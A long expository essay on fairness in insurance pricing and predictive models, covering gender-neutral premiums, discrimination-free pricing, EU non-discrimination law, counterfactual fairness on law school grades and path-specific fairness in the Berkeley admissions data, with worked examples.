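At the time of the ruling, New Law Journal's *Court rules gender-based insurance premiums are unlawful* (2011) reported that, according to research for the Association of British Insurers, car premiums for young women would rise by up to 25 per cent. Newcastle University (2016) cites an analysis by the comparison website GoCompare of seven million British quotes from the first year, November 2012 to November 2013. Premiums fell by £146 overall and rose only for women aged 17 to 20, by £9.

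These figures show that the feared jump did not occur, but they cannot show what effect the ruling had, because young women's premiums might have fallen along with everyone else's without it. Newcastle University itself describes the British evidence as limited. It also points out that the Court required equal prices but left their level to insurers, who could comply by charging men less. Some earlier evidence suggests that insurers do not always do so. Aseervatham and colleagues cite studies that found car premiums rose after Montana and Michigan introduced unisex rates, and studies by Oxera in which unisex premiums in Belgium and the Netherlands exceeded the weighted average of separate premiums for men and women. Possible explanations include the cost of recalculating prices and insurers' uncertainty about which customers they would attract.

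Aseervatham and colleagues studied the narrower question of how much of the difference between the sexes remains if an insurer just deletes sex from its formula. They simulated the new prices using about 37,000 contracts held with a German car insurer in 2011, before the ban. Men in the sample drove more powerful cars, averaging 84 kilowatts against 68 for women, so engine power could partly substitute for sex. For most ages there was little substitution, and deleting sex nearly eliminated its effect. The substitution was significant among young and old drivers, and strongest for young women.

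### Averaging the price over the sexes

A method of preventing such substitution is to estimate costs with sex included and then average it out. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, gave this idea a general mathematical form, though the economists Pope and Sydnor had proposed essentially the same procedure in 2011. Write D for sex and X for the factors an insurer may use. The best-estimate price, μ(X, D), is the expected cost of a person with those characteristics. The discrimination-free price is

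h(X) = Σ μ(X, d) P(D = d),

where the sum runs over both sexes and P(D = d) is each sex's share of all customers. If men cost 600 a year on average, women cost 400, their numbers are equal and the insurer knows nothing else, everyone pays 500.

Calibration by sex fails by design, because among people who pay 500, the men cost 600 and the women 400. The flat price satisfies equalised odds, but only because everybody pays the same. Women now pay 100 more than they cost and men 100 less. Economists worry that low-risk customers who have to subsidise others will leave, which would push up the price for those who remain. Aseervatham and colleagues cite several authors who think this danger is exaggerated, and in car insurance the law limits it, at least for the liability cover that German drivers must buy.

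When the insurer also uses other factors, the same formula removes some effects of sex and leaves others. Suppose 75 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women drive powerful cars. A powerful car adds 100 to anyone's expected cost, and at equal engine power a man's expected cost is 150 higher than a woman's. The invented figures below reproduce the averages of 600 and 400.

| | Ordinary car | Powerful car | Average for men | Average for women |
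|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, men | 525 | 625 | 600 | – |
| Expected cost, women | 375 | 475 | – | 400 |
| Price with sex deleted | 412.50 | 587.50 | 543.75 | 456.25 |
| Discrimination-free price | 450 | 550 | 525 | 475 |

Deleting sex from the formula produces a surcharge of 175 for a powerful car, although the car adds only 100 to the cost. The other 75 arises because three quarters of the people with powerful cars are men. The discrimination-free price charges 100, since it weights the sexes equally for both kinds of car. It removes the difference of 150 between men and women with the same car, and it stops the car from serving as a sign of the driver's sex. Men still pay 50 more on average because the price keeps the effect that sex has on accident costs through the choice of car.

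*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes the method as removing both the direct and the indirect causal effects of the protected attribute. The table shows that this description holds only when comparing people with the same car. A man who would have bought an ordinary car had he been a woman still pays 100 more than he would have paid as a woman, so the price is not counterfactually fair in the basic sense. The method treats the path through the car as fair, roughly as the Commission's guideline does.

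The price also fails both calibration and equalised odds. It fails calibration because, among people who pay 550, men cost 150 more than women on average. If every accident costs 5,000, an expected cost of 625 means a 12.5 per cent chance of an accident. The price then fails equalised odds because 78 per cent of the men who have an accident pay the higher price, compared with only 30 per cent of the women who have one.

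Lindholm and colleagues do not claim that their price corrects an injustice. They note that swapping the words "man" and "woman" in their examples would not change the method, and they take the list of protected attributes from the law. Their price may fail to cover the insurer's costs. In their health insurance example, women claim more often than men and are more likely to smoke, and the averaged prices cover only 110.77 of 112 claims. The insurer can close the gap by weighting women's costs at 48.3 per cent instead of 44.8 per cent, their actual share of customers. As with the red car, the insurer must collect the protected attribute for any of these calculations.

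A causal argument supports the formula when sex affects both X and the cost, X affects the cost, and nothing else affects both X and the cost. h(X) is then the expected cost after an intervention that sets X to a given value for a randomly chosen customer. The red car example violates the last condition, because aggressiveness influences both the colour of the car and the accidents. The best-estimate price in that example is X − A, and averaging over A, which has mean 0, gives X. The two drivers of average aggressiveness therefore get predictions of 1 and −1. The gap between them is twice as large as when the insurer ignores race, even though the formula is discrimination-free by definition. Engine power may resemble colour. If aggressive people buy powerful cars, part of the surcharge is a penalty for aggressiveness, and men who choose such cars for other reasons pay it too.

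### Fairness metrics and EU non-discrimination law

Insurers must therefore give up calibration by sex in their prices. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021) that EU law gives reason to distrust many such criteria more generally. Russell had also co-written the two papers that proposed predicting the fair components of an outcome. The three call a metric "bias preserving" if a perfect prediction, Ŷ = Y, always satisfies it. Equalised odds and calibration are both bias preserving. A metric is "bias transforming" if a perfect prediction can fail it, as it fails demographic parity when base rates differ.

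Wachter and colleagues argue from the view that EU law aims at substantive equality, which means reducing existing inequalities as well as treating like cases alike. A bias-preserving metric uses the existing distribution of outcomes as its standard. They conclude that such metrics fit poorly with the law's aim where past inequality has shaped the outcomes, and that anyone who uses them to make decisions in those cases should have to justify the choice.

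A "bias preserving" metric would preserve bias if the outcome were biased, but the label does not show that the outcome is biased. In the red car example, both criteria are labelled bias preserving and do no harm. Test-Achats only partly supports the legal claim. The Court did refuse to let accurate statistics justify different prices, but in car insurance the ruling spared young men a high price and risked raising the price for young women. It is hard to describe that as undoing a historical disadvantage, and the ruling looks more like a ban on insurers judging individuals by their sex.

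Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, doubt that legal rules correspond to metrics at all. They write that if a developer asks what value of a metric makes a system lawful, the answer is usually some version of "it depends". EU law, with few exceptions, bans direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably on grounds of a protected characteristic. The fair formula for the red car, X − A, would conflict with this rule because it charges two people with the same car different prices based on their race. Averaging avoids the conflict because two customers with the same car pay the same, even though sex enters the estimates.

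Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits, which excludes most women. Such a rule is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Statistics can help prove the disadvantage, though a claimant need not use them, and no metric measures whether the aim was legitimate or whether a milder rule would have served it. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers with a demographic parity constraint on three standard datasets, and similarly concluded in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* that whether the result is legally fair depends on the case and on the justification offered.

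Weerts and colleagues nonetheless partly agree with Wachter and colleagues about the law's aims. They argue that an employer who bases new recruits' pay on their previous salaries may commit indirect discrimination, because the practice tends to perpetuate the pay gap between men and women. A model that predicted those salaries perfectly would satisfy equalised odds and calibration, but this would not give the employer a defence.

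## Law school grades: computing the fair components of an outcome

A university that does not want its predictions to pass on the effects of race and sex needs a target other than actual grades, and a way to compute it. This was easy in the red car example because a known equation linked aggressiveness to the colour of the car, but nobody knows the equations behind real grades. Kusner and colleagues tried their method on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The survey records each student's race, sex, score on the law school entrance exam (the LSAT), and average grades before law school and in the first year. The task is to predict the first-year grade from the rest, as an admissions office might.

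Kusner and colleagues believe that social factors linked to race and sex bias all three measures. This is an assumption that the survey alone could not prove, since it can only show that groups differ on average. If it is true, the protected attributes affect both the outcome and the only two features that could help predict it.

### Three levels of assumptions

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a fair predictor, each requiring stronger assumptions than the last. Level 1 uses only observed features that race and sex do not affect. The modeller needs to know which variables are downstream of the protected attributes, but not the equations that relate them. The law school data has no features unaffected by race and sex, so Level 1 could only give every applicant the same prediction.

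Level 2 adds a hidden variable that the modeller believes to be a cause of the scores. Kusner and colleagues call theirs knowledge, K, and assume that it has the same bell-shaped distribution in every group. With R for race and S for sex, their model is

earlier grades = b₁ + w₁K + r₁R + s₁S + noise,

LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + w₂K + r₂R + s₂S)),

first-year grade = w₃K + r₃R + s₃S + noise.

The second line means that the LSAT score varies randomly around an average that depends on knowledge (K), race and sex. A computer program estimates the coefficients, then works out which values of K are plausible for each student given their race, sex, LSAT score and earlier grades. A regression then predicts first-year grades from K alone. The prediction for a new applicant is an average over the plausible values of K.

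Level 3 assumes that each score is exactly the sum of an effect of race and sex and a personal remainder:

LSAT = b + rR + sS + ε.

A regression of LSAT scores on race and sex estimates the first three terms, and subtracting them from a student's score leaves the residual, ε. Kusner and colleagues do the same for earlier grades, then predict first-year grades from the two residuals, which are the "fair components" of the scores in this model. All three levels remove every effect of race and sex, though the paper also defines a version that keeps effects along causal paths judged fair.

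This example applies the residual method to invented numbers for one test and two groups. Group 0 makes up three quarters of the students and averages 37 points on the test, while group 1 averages 29. First-year grades are scaled to average 0 across all students, with group 0 averaging 0.2 and group 1 averaging −0.6. Within each group, an extra test point is associated with an extra 0.05 in the first-year grade. One student from each group scores 35, the average for all students.

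| | Student in group 0 | Student in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 35 | 35 |
| Group's average score | 37 | 29 |
| Residual | −2 | +6 |
| Prediction from score and group | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Prediction from score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from residual | −0.1 | +0.3 |

A regression that uses group membership lowers the second student's predicted grade, because group 1 gets lower first-year grades. The residual method raises the prediction, because 35 is a high score for group 1. Under the model, this student would have scored 43 as a member of group 0.

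The drawback is that the residual prediction fails both calibration and equalised odds. Among students with a residual prediction of 0.3, first-year grades average 0.5 in group 0 and −0.3 in group 1. This difference of 0.8 is the whole gap between the groups' first-year grades. Among students who earn the same first-year grade, those in group 1 had higher predictions on average. Silva admits that whatever held a student back before admission is likely to continue at university, so an admissions office that uses the residual prediction should expect this gap.

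### What the reported errors measure

Kusner and colleagues fitted their models to four fifths of the students and tested them on the rest. The error below is the root mean squared error, roughly the typical distance between predicted and actual first-year grades.

| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, earlier grades, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT, earlier grades | 0.894 |
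| Residual (Level 3) | the two residuals | 0.918 |
| Latent knowledge (Level 2) | K | 0.929 |

They say the method sacrifices a little accuracy for fairness. But they measured accuracy against actual first-year grades, which by their own assumptions contain the bias the method is meant to leave out.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose that all the regressions are linear. Write Y for the first-year grade and m(A) for what a regression on race and sex alone predicts, so that Y = m(A) + ε₃, where ε₃ is the residual of the first-year grade itself. The residuals ε₁ and ε₂ of the two earlier scores are uncorrelated with race and sex, so the full regression and the residual regression give them the same weights:

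full prediction = m(A) + β₁ε₁ + β₂ε₂,

residual prediction = average grade + β₁ε₁ + β₂ε₂.

The full prediction misses Y by ε₃ − β₁ε₁ − β₂ε₂. The residual prediction misses its proper target, the average grade plus ε₃, by the same amount. Measured against that target, the two errors would therefore swap, to about 0.873 for the residual method and 0.918 for the full model. The swap is exact for the students used for fitting and approximate for the others. The table cannot show that fairness made prediction worse, because the ranking of the two models depends on which grade one thinks they should predict.

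The errors are also no basis for choosing between Level 2 and Level 3. Level 3's residuals predict grades better than Level 2's K, but that doesn't mean the stronger assumptions behind them are true. They predict better because they keep everything in the two scores that distinguishes a student from others of the same race and sex, while K keeps only what the scores have in common.

Kusner and colleagues also checked how far the two ordinary predictors were from counterfactual fairness. They assumed the Level 2 model was true, generated scores for each student under a different race or sex, and compared the resulting predictions. Changing race shifted the predictions of both, though less for the unaware one. Changing sex barely changed them, because the fitted effects of sex on the two scores were small. These results depend on the model being right, an assumption Kusner and colleagues defend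 as normal practice for causal methods.

### Is a residual what a fair prediction should aim at?

A residual contains everything about a score that race and sex do not explain, including the effects of hard work, a private tutor or a bad night's sleep before the exam. The method compares a white man from a poor family with the average white man, so it makes no allowance for his poverty. Calling the hidden variable K "knowledge" doesn't avoid the difficulty, because K is assumed to have the same distribution in every group. If unequal schools teach some groups less, then race affects actual knowledge, and K must be something else. Silva says that such names serve mainly to explain the idea.

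The residual removes the effect of race only if race changes everyone's score by the same amount. Suppose that being in group 1 lowers scores by eight points on average, as in the table, but half the group loses two points and the other half loses fourteen. Two students who would each have scored 37 in group 0 now score 35 and 23. Their residuals are +6 and −6, so the method ranks the student who suffered less discrimination far above the one who suffered more. A counterfactually fair predictor would give them the same prediction.

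As in the coin example, no data can show which account is correct, because nobody takes the exam as a member of both groups.

The model is partly testable, because if race and sex only shift the scores, the residuals must have the same distribution in every group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, reran the law school study with four groups, by race and sex, and compared how the members of each group ranked. They found no sign of a difference in the latent variable of Level 2 (p = 0.95), but the LSAT residuals differed by far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸). The predictions based on the residuals also differed between groups. Taken at face value, the difference in the residuals refutes the simple additive model for these data.

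### The dispute over demographic parity

Because we can only check for independence from race and sex, counterfactual fairness may seem to add nothing to demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter argue for this view in two steps. First, if the background variables are independent of the protected attributes, so is any prediction that uses only those variables, with the exceptions already noted. Second, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and declare its output to be the latent variable. The predictor is then counterfactually fair in a causal model where race does not affect this variable.

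The second step is valid but proves little, because nothing connects the invented causal model with how students got their scores. Silva's example of standardising within each group, mentioned earlier for loans, makes the gap precise. Let X₀ and X₁ be the scores that the same student would get as a member of group 0 and of group 1. Suppose that both follow a bell curve, with correlation ρ between them, and let the prediction be the standardised score:

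Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A,

where μ_A and σ_A are the group's average and standard deviation. Ŷ is independent of A whatever ρ is. But a student in group 0 whose standardised score is z would, in group 1, have had one drawn from a bell curve with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². Only ρ = 1 guarantees the same score again. If ρ = 0.5, a student 1.5 standard deviations above the average had only a 19 per cent chance of standing that high or higher in the other group. No data reveal ρ. The additive model sets it to 1 by assumption, since it gives each student a single residual that would be the same in either group.

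Rosenblatt and Witter say that they consider a case in which someone has only a predictor and can choose the causal model freely, so their theorem is weaker than their title suggests. Their practical complaint is stronger. They compared Kusner and colleagues' methods with the simple rule of standardising an ordinary prediction within each group. That rule had an error of 0.919, compared with 0.936 for latent knowledge and 0.908 for the residuals in their rerun. Latent knowledge and the simple rule both satisfied demographic parity, yet they ranked 40 randomly chosen Black men very differently. An applicant who loses a place because of that choice could reasonably ask for a justification, and the only one available is a causal model that can't be tested.

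Rosenblatt and Witter also found unstable rankings for the residual method. This is odd because the full and residual predictions in the algebra above differ only by m(A), which is the same for everyone of a given race and sex. If the linear regressions are fitted accurately, both predictions must therefore rank 40 Black men in the same order. The instability probably comes from how they fitted or specified this model, which weakens their evidence against the residual method too. Silva writes that he does not understand what their version of Level 3 does. He also points out that first-year grades in these data are so noisy that even an ordinary regression ranks students poorly.

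### Students who never reached law school

The survey covers only people who got into law school. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that this undermines the usual causal models, which assume that the background variables are independent of race and sex among the people in the data. For sex, this means that if the men who applied to law school had been born female, they would have looked just like the women who did apply. Fawkes and colleagues observe that one normally expects such a match only in a randomised trial. In the 1950s, most men at college would probably not have gone had they been women.

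Suppose a background variable U takes the values 30, 40 and 50 equally often in both groups, members of group 1 lose ten points on the test, and law schools admit everyone who scores at least 30. Students in group 0 score 30, 40 and 50, so all are admitted, with an average of 40. Students in group 1 score 20, 30 and 40. Those who score 20 are not admitted and never appear in the data, so the observed average is 35. The observed gap between the groups is therefore five points, half the true effect. A student in group 1 with U = 50 scores 40 and gets a residual of +5, while a student in group 0 with the same U scores 50 and gets +10. The method underrates everyone in group 1 by five points because it does not account for the missing weakest third of the group.

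Fawkes and colleagues prove that no model with independent background variables can give the right counterfactuals unless selection balances out in a very particular way, and they see no reason to expect that at law schools. For one widely used set of census data, they could rule out every such model from the selection rules alone. For the law school data, they argue against these models but do not prove that they fail. A proof would require that, for some combination of scores, more than 75.3 per cent of the women with those scores are in the data. They conclude that when the independence assumption fails, a predictor that is fair according to the model guarantees only demographic parity among the selected people. For race, they would not accept the assumption even in the whole population, since a child's race is correlated from birth with the parents' education, income and neighbourhood.

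The paper's most persuasive example concerns disability. Suppose a disability halves the time a person can study each day. Someone who nevertheless finishes college, takes the LSAT and applies to law school is probably exceptional, and would have done exceptionally well without the disability. Yet on average, the standard model equates disabled applicants with ordinary applicants who have no disability.

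Silva replies that counterfactual fairness does recognise the exceptional candidate. Suppose two candidates have the same score, only one of them is disabled, and the disability can only lower a score. The disabled candidate would have scored the same or higher without the disability, and the other candidate would have scored the same or lower with it. Any predictor that rises with both of a person's possible scores, with and without the disability, therefore ranks the disabled candidate at least as high as the other.

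With a score of 40, the student in group 1 gets a residual of +5 and a student in group 0 gets 0, which is the ordering Silva promises. The objection is also right about this example, because the student in group 1 still ranks below the student in group 0 with the same U. Silva's argument assumes correct counterfactuals, and the objection is that commonly used models do not supply them. He agrees that selection is an extremely important problem, and sees it as a problem for causal modelling in general, and therefore for counterfactual fairness.

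### Is race a separate cause of test scores?

Better data on applicants would help with selection, but would not answer a more basic objection in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020). An arrow from race to test scores implies that race is separate from its effects. Causal modellers need this separation so that they can change one mechanism in a graph without changing the others, a property known as modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that social categories can be separated from their effects in this way.

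Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the point with religion. Attending Mass and accepting the Pope's authority are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of being Catholic. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the expectation that mathematics is for men is similarly part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. If unequal schooling is likewise part of what race is in America, it makes no sense to subtract the effect of race from an LSAT score and regard the rest as the student's own. They would rather researchers set out what makes up a social category, and then argue about which ways of acting on it are wrong.

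Kusner and colleagues' defence, that "changing race" stands for a bundle of more specific changes, answers part of this objection. Silva adds that race can be complex and still have aspects that can be causes. That is true, and experiments that vary the names on job applications show it for perceived race. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to more than race having many parts, and the law school model estimates a single number for race and subtracts it, without singling out any part.

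*Beneath every application of causal inference to ML…*, a 2023 blog post by Jessica, quotes an example from Hu that shows how much can depend on this vagueness. Jamal is a Black pupil with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart could have the same average at the same school, 3.9 if one adjusts for the gap between Black and white pupils at that school, or 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby if one adjusts for the national gap. The definition of counterfactual fairness doesn't specify which comparison is right, and the residual method requires the same choice whenever it subtracts a group average. Kusner and colleagues' equations use one adjustment for all 163 law schools, and a separate adjustment for each college or region would produce different residuals.

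Some causal modellers have since made concessions. Joshua Loftus, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, also co-wrote *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024), which accepts that interventions on race may not fit the formal framework and replaces them with "backtracking" counterfactuals. A backtracking counterfactual leaves a person's race as it is and describes what else would have had to be different for the person to get another prediction. Under this approach, a predictor treats people equally if the circumstances that would lead to a given prediction are the same for everyone.

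Bynum and colleagues applied this test to 5,000 of the law students and four predictors: one based on residuals, one using all features, one ignoring race and sex, and one random. When they counted the LSAT score itself among a student's opportunities, all four failed. A random predictor treats all applicants alike, so its failure reflects their unequal LSAT scores. Bynum and colleagues draw the same lesson from their simulations, where the criterion could have been met only by changing the process that made qualifications unequal. The test is therefore better for describing inequality among applicants than for choosing a predictor. It doesn't require saying what changing race means, but it still relies on additive equations for the LSAT and earlier grades, so the doubts about the residuals remain.

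### Estimates when the graph or the ability is uncertain

A modeller who accepts race as a cause must still decide which variables affect which, and ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, propose testing a predictor on many plausible graphs instead of one. The user states any known constraints, such as that no other variable affects sex. An algorithm then searches for graphs that fit the data and repeats the search on 100 random resamples of it. For each graph, the procedure computes everyone's counterfactual features and counts how many people would have got a different decision. The spread of these counts shows how much the fairness result depends on the graph.

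In a simulation with one protected attribute and two features, specifying that the attribute came first greatly reduced the disagreement between graphs. Valério and colleagues also tried forbidding any arrow from the attribute to the first feature. The counterfactual scores then varied least of all, and the estimated share of changed decisions fell. A user who imposed this ban by mistake would therefore see little variation in the scores and underestimate the unfairness. The spread also leaves out other sources of uncertainty. The search algorithm assumes no hidden common causes and no selection, which is implausible for law students, and different equations can fit the same graph.

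Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, start from the opposite situation, in which the graph is simple and a student's ability is known, but chance also affects the scores. In their counterfactual, a student keeps their ability, but chance events, such as a noisy neighbour disturbing their homework, are redrawn at random. Under this definition, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity at each level of ability. This avoids Silva's unknown correlation ρ, because one needs to know only how students of equal ability score in each group, not how the same student's luck would have carried over to the other group.

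The method corrects an existing prediction in two steps. It first finds a student's rank among people of the same group and similar ability. It then averages the predictions at that rank across all groups, weighted by group size. For example, if a student is at the 70th percentile, where the prediction is 0.4 in group 0 and −0.2 in group 1, and group 0 makes up three quarters of the students, the corrected prediction is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × (−0.2) = 0.25. Anyone of this ability and rank gets the same prediction, whichever group they belong to. Unlike the Level 2 predictor, which uses ability alone, this one distinguishes between students of equal ability who did better or worse in their earlier work.

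Generali Lince and colleagues tested it on the Black and white students in the law school data, using Kusner and colleagues' latent knowledge as the measure of ability. The table compares each method with an ordinary regression. Unfairness here means the distance between the predictions for Black and white students of equal ability.

| Method | Increase in error | Unfairness remaining |
|---|---|---|
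| Latent knowledge alone | 8.6% | 0.15% |
| Demographic parity, ignoring ability | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| Optimal transport | 5.4% | 0.9% |

The new method is nearly as accurate as plain demographic parity and leaves about a tenth as much unfairness. This is also relevant to the earlier dispute, because a prediction can satisfy demographic parity overall while students of equal ability still get different predictions. Error is again measured against actual first-year grades, so part of the increase comes from deliberately removing the gap between groups.

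The results depend on the measure of ability. When Generali Lince and colleagues estimated it with a neural network instead, their method increased the error by only 0.2 per cent and left 20 per cent of the unfairness at equal ability. But 77 per cent of the overall difference between the predictions for Black and white students remained. If ability were independent of race, as their model requires, equal predictions at every level of ability would mean equal predictions overall. The large remaining difference suggests that the network's estimate of ability itself varied with race, and they warn that bias may persist in such a case. The method probably lost so little accuracy because it kept much of the difference it was supposed to remove.

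## Berkeley admissions: when only some causal paths are unfair

The law school methods aim to remove every effect of race and sex. Many people find some of these effects acceptable, and the standard example is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. Berkeley had 12,763 applicants and admitted about 44 per cent of the men and 35 per cent of the women. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues looked for the departments responsible, but found that most departments admitted men and women at similar rates. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

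*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications.

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
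| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| Total | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Half of the men but only 7 per cent of the women applied to departments A and B, where most applicants got in. When Freedman and colleagues averaged the six departments' admission rates with the same weights for both sexes, they got 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women.

Bickel and his colleagues still saw a problem. In a passage that Loftus and colleagues quote, they wrote that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards fields that were more crowded, less well funded and often worse for finding a job.

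Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, draw such a case as a graph with two paths from sex (A) to admission (Y). The direct path, A → Y, represents committees treating equally qualified applicants to the same department differently because of their sex. The other path, A → D → Y, runs through the choice of department (D). Qualifications also affect admission, but sex does not affect them in this graph. Hardly anyone defends the direct path, and the dispute is about the path through the department.

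### When the outcome is itself a decision

Unlike a loan default, admission is a committee's decision, so a model trained on old admission files learns to imitate the committees. The errors that equalised odds counts are then disagreements with a committee's decision, which may itself have been wrong.

Suppose ten men and ten women apply, with one man and one woman at each qualification level from 1 to 10. A prejudiced committee admits men from level 5 upwards but women only from level 7. A model ignores sex and admits everyone from level 6 upwards. Of the applicants the committee rejected, the model admits none of the four men and one of the six women. Of those the committee admitted, it admits five of the six men and all four women. Both rates are higher for women, so by the standard of equalised odds the model favours them. Yet its one false positive is a woman whom the committee would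 have admitted if she had been a man. Calibration fails too, because the committee admitted all five of the men the model selects but only four of the five women.

A model that imitates past decisions can also make a small difference large. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company that used to hire 51 per cent of male applicants and 49 per cent of female applicants. A model that knows only an applicant's sex, and predicts the more likely result, selects every man and no woman. Something similar would happen with the six Berkeley departments, even if the model knew only which department each person applied to. If it admitted people whose chance of admission exceeded one half, it would admit everyone who applied to A or B and nobody else. It would therefore admit 51 per cent of the men and 7 per cent of the women, increasing the gap from 14 points to 44.

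### Matching the criterion to the paths

Chiappa and Isaac propose a rule for choosing a criterion. If every causal path from the attribute to the outcome is unfair, the prediction should satisfy demographic parity. If every path is fair, equalised odds and calibration are suitable, since they let predictions differ between groups as the outcomes do. If even one path is unfair, equalised odds and calibration are both inappropriate, because neither requires the prediction to exclude the unfair influence.

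When every path is fair but base rates differ, equalised odds and calibration conflict, and the rule does not determine which to choose. When a path is unfair, Chiappa and Isaac rely on the familiar point that a perfect prediction passes both tests, which shows only that passing them is not enough. In the example of the prejudiced committee, a model that ignores sex fails both tests, which provides the reason their argument lacks.

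Both criteria become useful again if the university compares predictions with a different outcome. In the example, it could use the decisions the committee would have made had it applied its cut-off for men to everyone. A model that reproduced those decisions would satisfy equalised odds and calibration without repeating the prejudice. But old files do not contain those decisions, so someone must work them out from a causal model.

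Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. Someone who accepts the explanation by department treats department as resolving. A prediction shows "unresolved discrimination" if a chain of arrows leads from sex to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable.

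If there are no resolving variables, avoiding unresolved discrimination is a causal counterpart of demographic parity. If the actual outcome is the only resolving variable, the requirement resembles equalised odds, because the attribute may influence the prediction only through the outcome. For Berkeley, treating the outcome as resolving means accepting the committees' past decisions as non-discriminatory, which is the point in dispute. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that frequencies alone are not, in general, enough to determine whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination.

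Labelling whole variables is convenient but coarse. Chiappa and Isaac point out that a college might lower admission rates in the departments that women tend to choose. The arrow from department to admission would then be unfair, but the influence of sex through department would still count as resolved because department is labelled a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller treatment would judge each path separately, but they consider this tedious in practice.

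### Changing sex along one path only

Judging paths separately requires a counterfactual in which a person's sex changes along some paths and stays the same along others. Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, let Q stand for qualifications, and let D measure how easy a department is to enter. Suppose that

D = 5 − 2A + U,

Y = 2Q + 3D − 4A,

where U is a background variable and Y is the committee's score. Applicants need 28 points. Two women, both with U = 0, apply to departments with D = 3. One has Q = 10 and scores 25, the other has Q = 9 and scores 23, and the committee rejects both.

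Y(a, D(a′)) is the score an applicant would get if the committee treated them as having sex a but they applied to D(a′), the department they would have chosen with sex a′. This is a nested counterfactual, since it contains one counterfactual, D(a′), inside another.

| Score | What changes | Woman with Q = 10 | Woman with Q = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(1, D(1)) | Nothing | 25 | 23 |
| Y(0, D(1)) | Treatment by the committee | 29 | 27 |
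| Y(0, D(0)) | Treatment and department | 35 | 33 |

The better qualified woman would have got into the department she applied to if the committee had treated her as it would a man, so she has a complaint whether or not the path through department choice is fair. The other woman would still have missed the cut-off. She would have got in only if she had also chosen a department the way men do, so whether the result wronged her depends on whether that path is fair.

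A prediction satisfies path-specific counterfactual fairness if it would have been the same had the attribute changed along the unfair paths only. If the direct path is unfair and the path through the department is fair, the requirement is

P(Ŷ(a′, D(a)) = y | Q = q, D = d, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a, D(a)) = y | Q = q, D = d, A = a).

The predictor 2Q + 3D meets this criterion because it drops the committee's four-point penalty and uses D, the department, unchanged. If the path through the department is also unfair, the predictor must replace D with D + 2A, the value each applicant would have had as a man. Chiappa and Isaac's general recipe is to use variables unchanged if the attribute does not affect them or affects them only through fair paths, and to correct the rest.

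A variable can lie on both a fair path and an unfair path. Loftus and colleagues extend the Berkeley case with a source of funding that depends on the applicant's department and, unfairly, on sex. Suppose F = D − A + V, where V is another background variable. A fair predictor cannot use F, but it can use F + A, which adds back the point that women lose because of their sex and keeps the difference between departments. Like the residuals for law students, this correction depends on how accurate the underlying equation is.

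### How large a permitted effect may be

Path-specific fairness removes the unfair effects but sets no limit on the fair ones. The business necessity rule of Plečko and Bareinboim, which came up in the loan example, does. Write C(A, Y) for the effect of the attribute on the outcome along a given path, and C(A, Ŷ) for its effect on the prediction along the same path. They require

C(A, Ŷ) = 0 if business necessity does not cover the path,

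C(A, Ŷ) = C(A, Y) if it does.

They call the second condition causal predictive parity. An invented university with an easy and a hard department illustrates it. Of every 100 applicants of each sex, 75 men and 25 women apply to the easy department, and the rest to the hard one. The easy department admits 60 per cent of its male applicants and 50 per cent of its female applicants, while the hard one admits 30 and 20 per cent. Overall, 52.5 per cent of men and 27.5 per cent of women get in. Of this 25-point gap, 10 points come from the committees' treatment of women and 15 from the applicants' choice of department.

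In the table below, the score is a predicted chance of admission. The calibration gap is the number of points by which men did better than women relative to their scores.

| Score | Easy department | Hard department | Gap in average score | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path justified | 40 | 40 | 0 | 25 |
| Only the department path justified | 55 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
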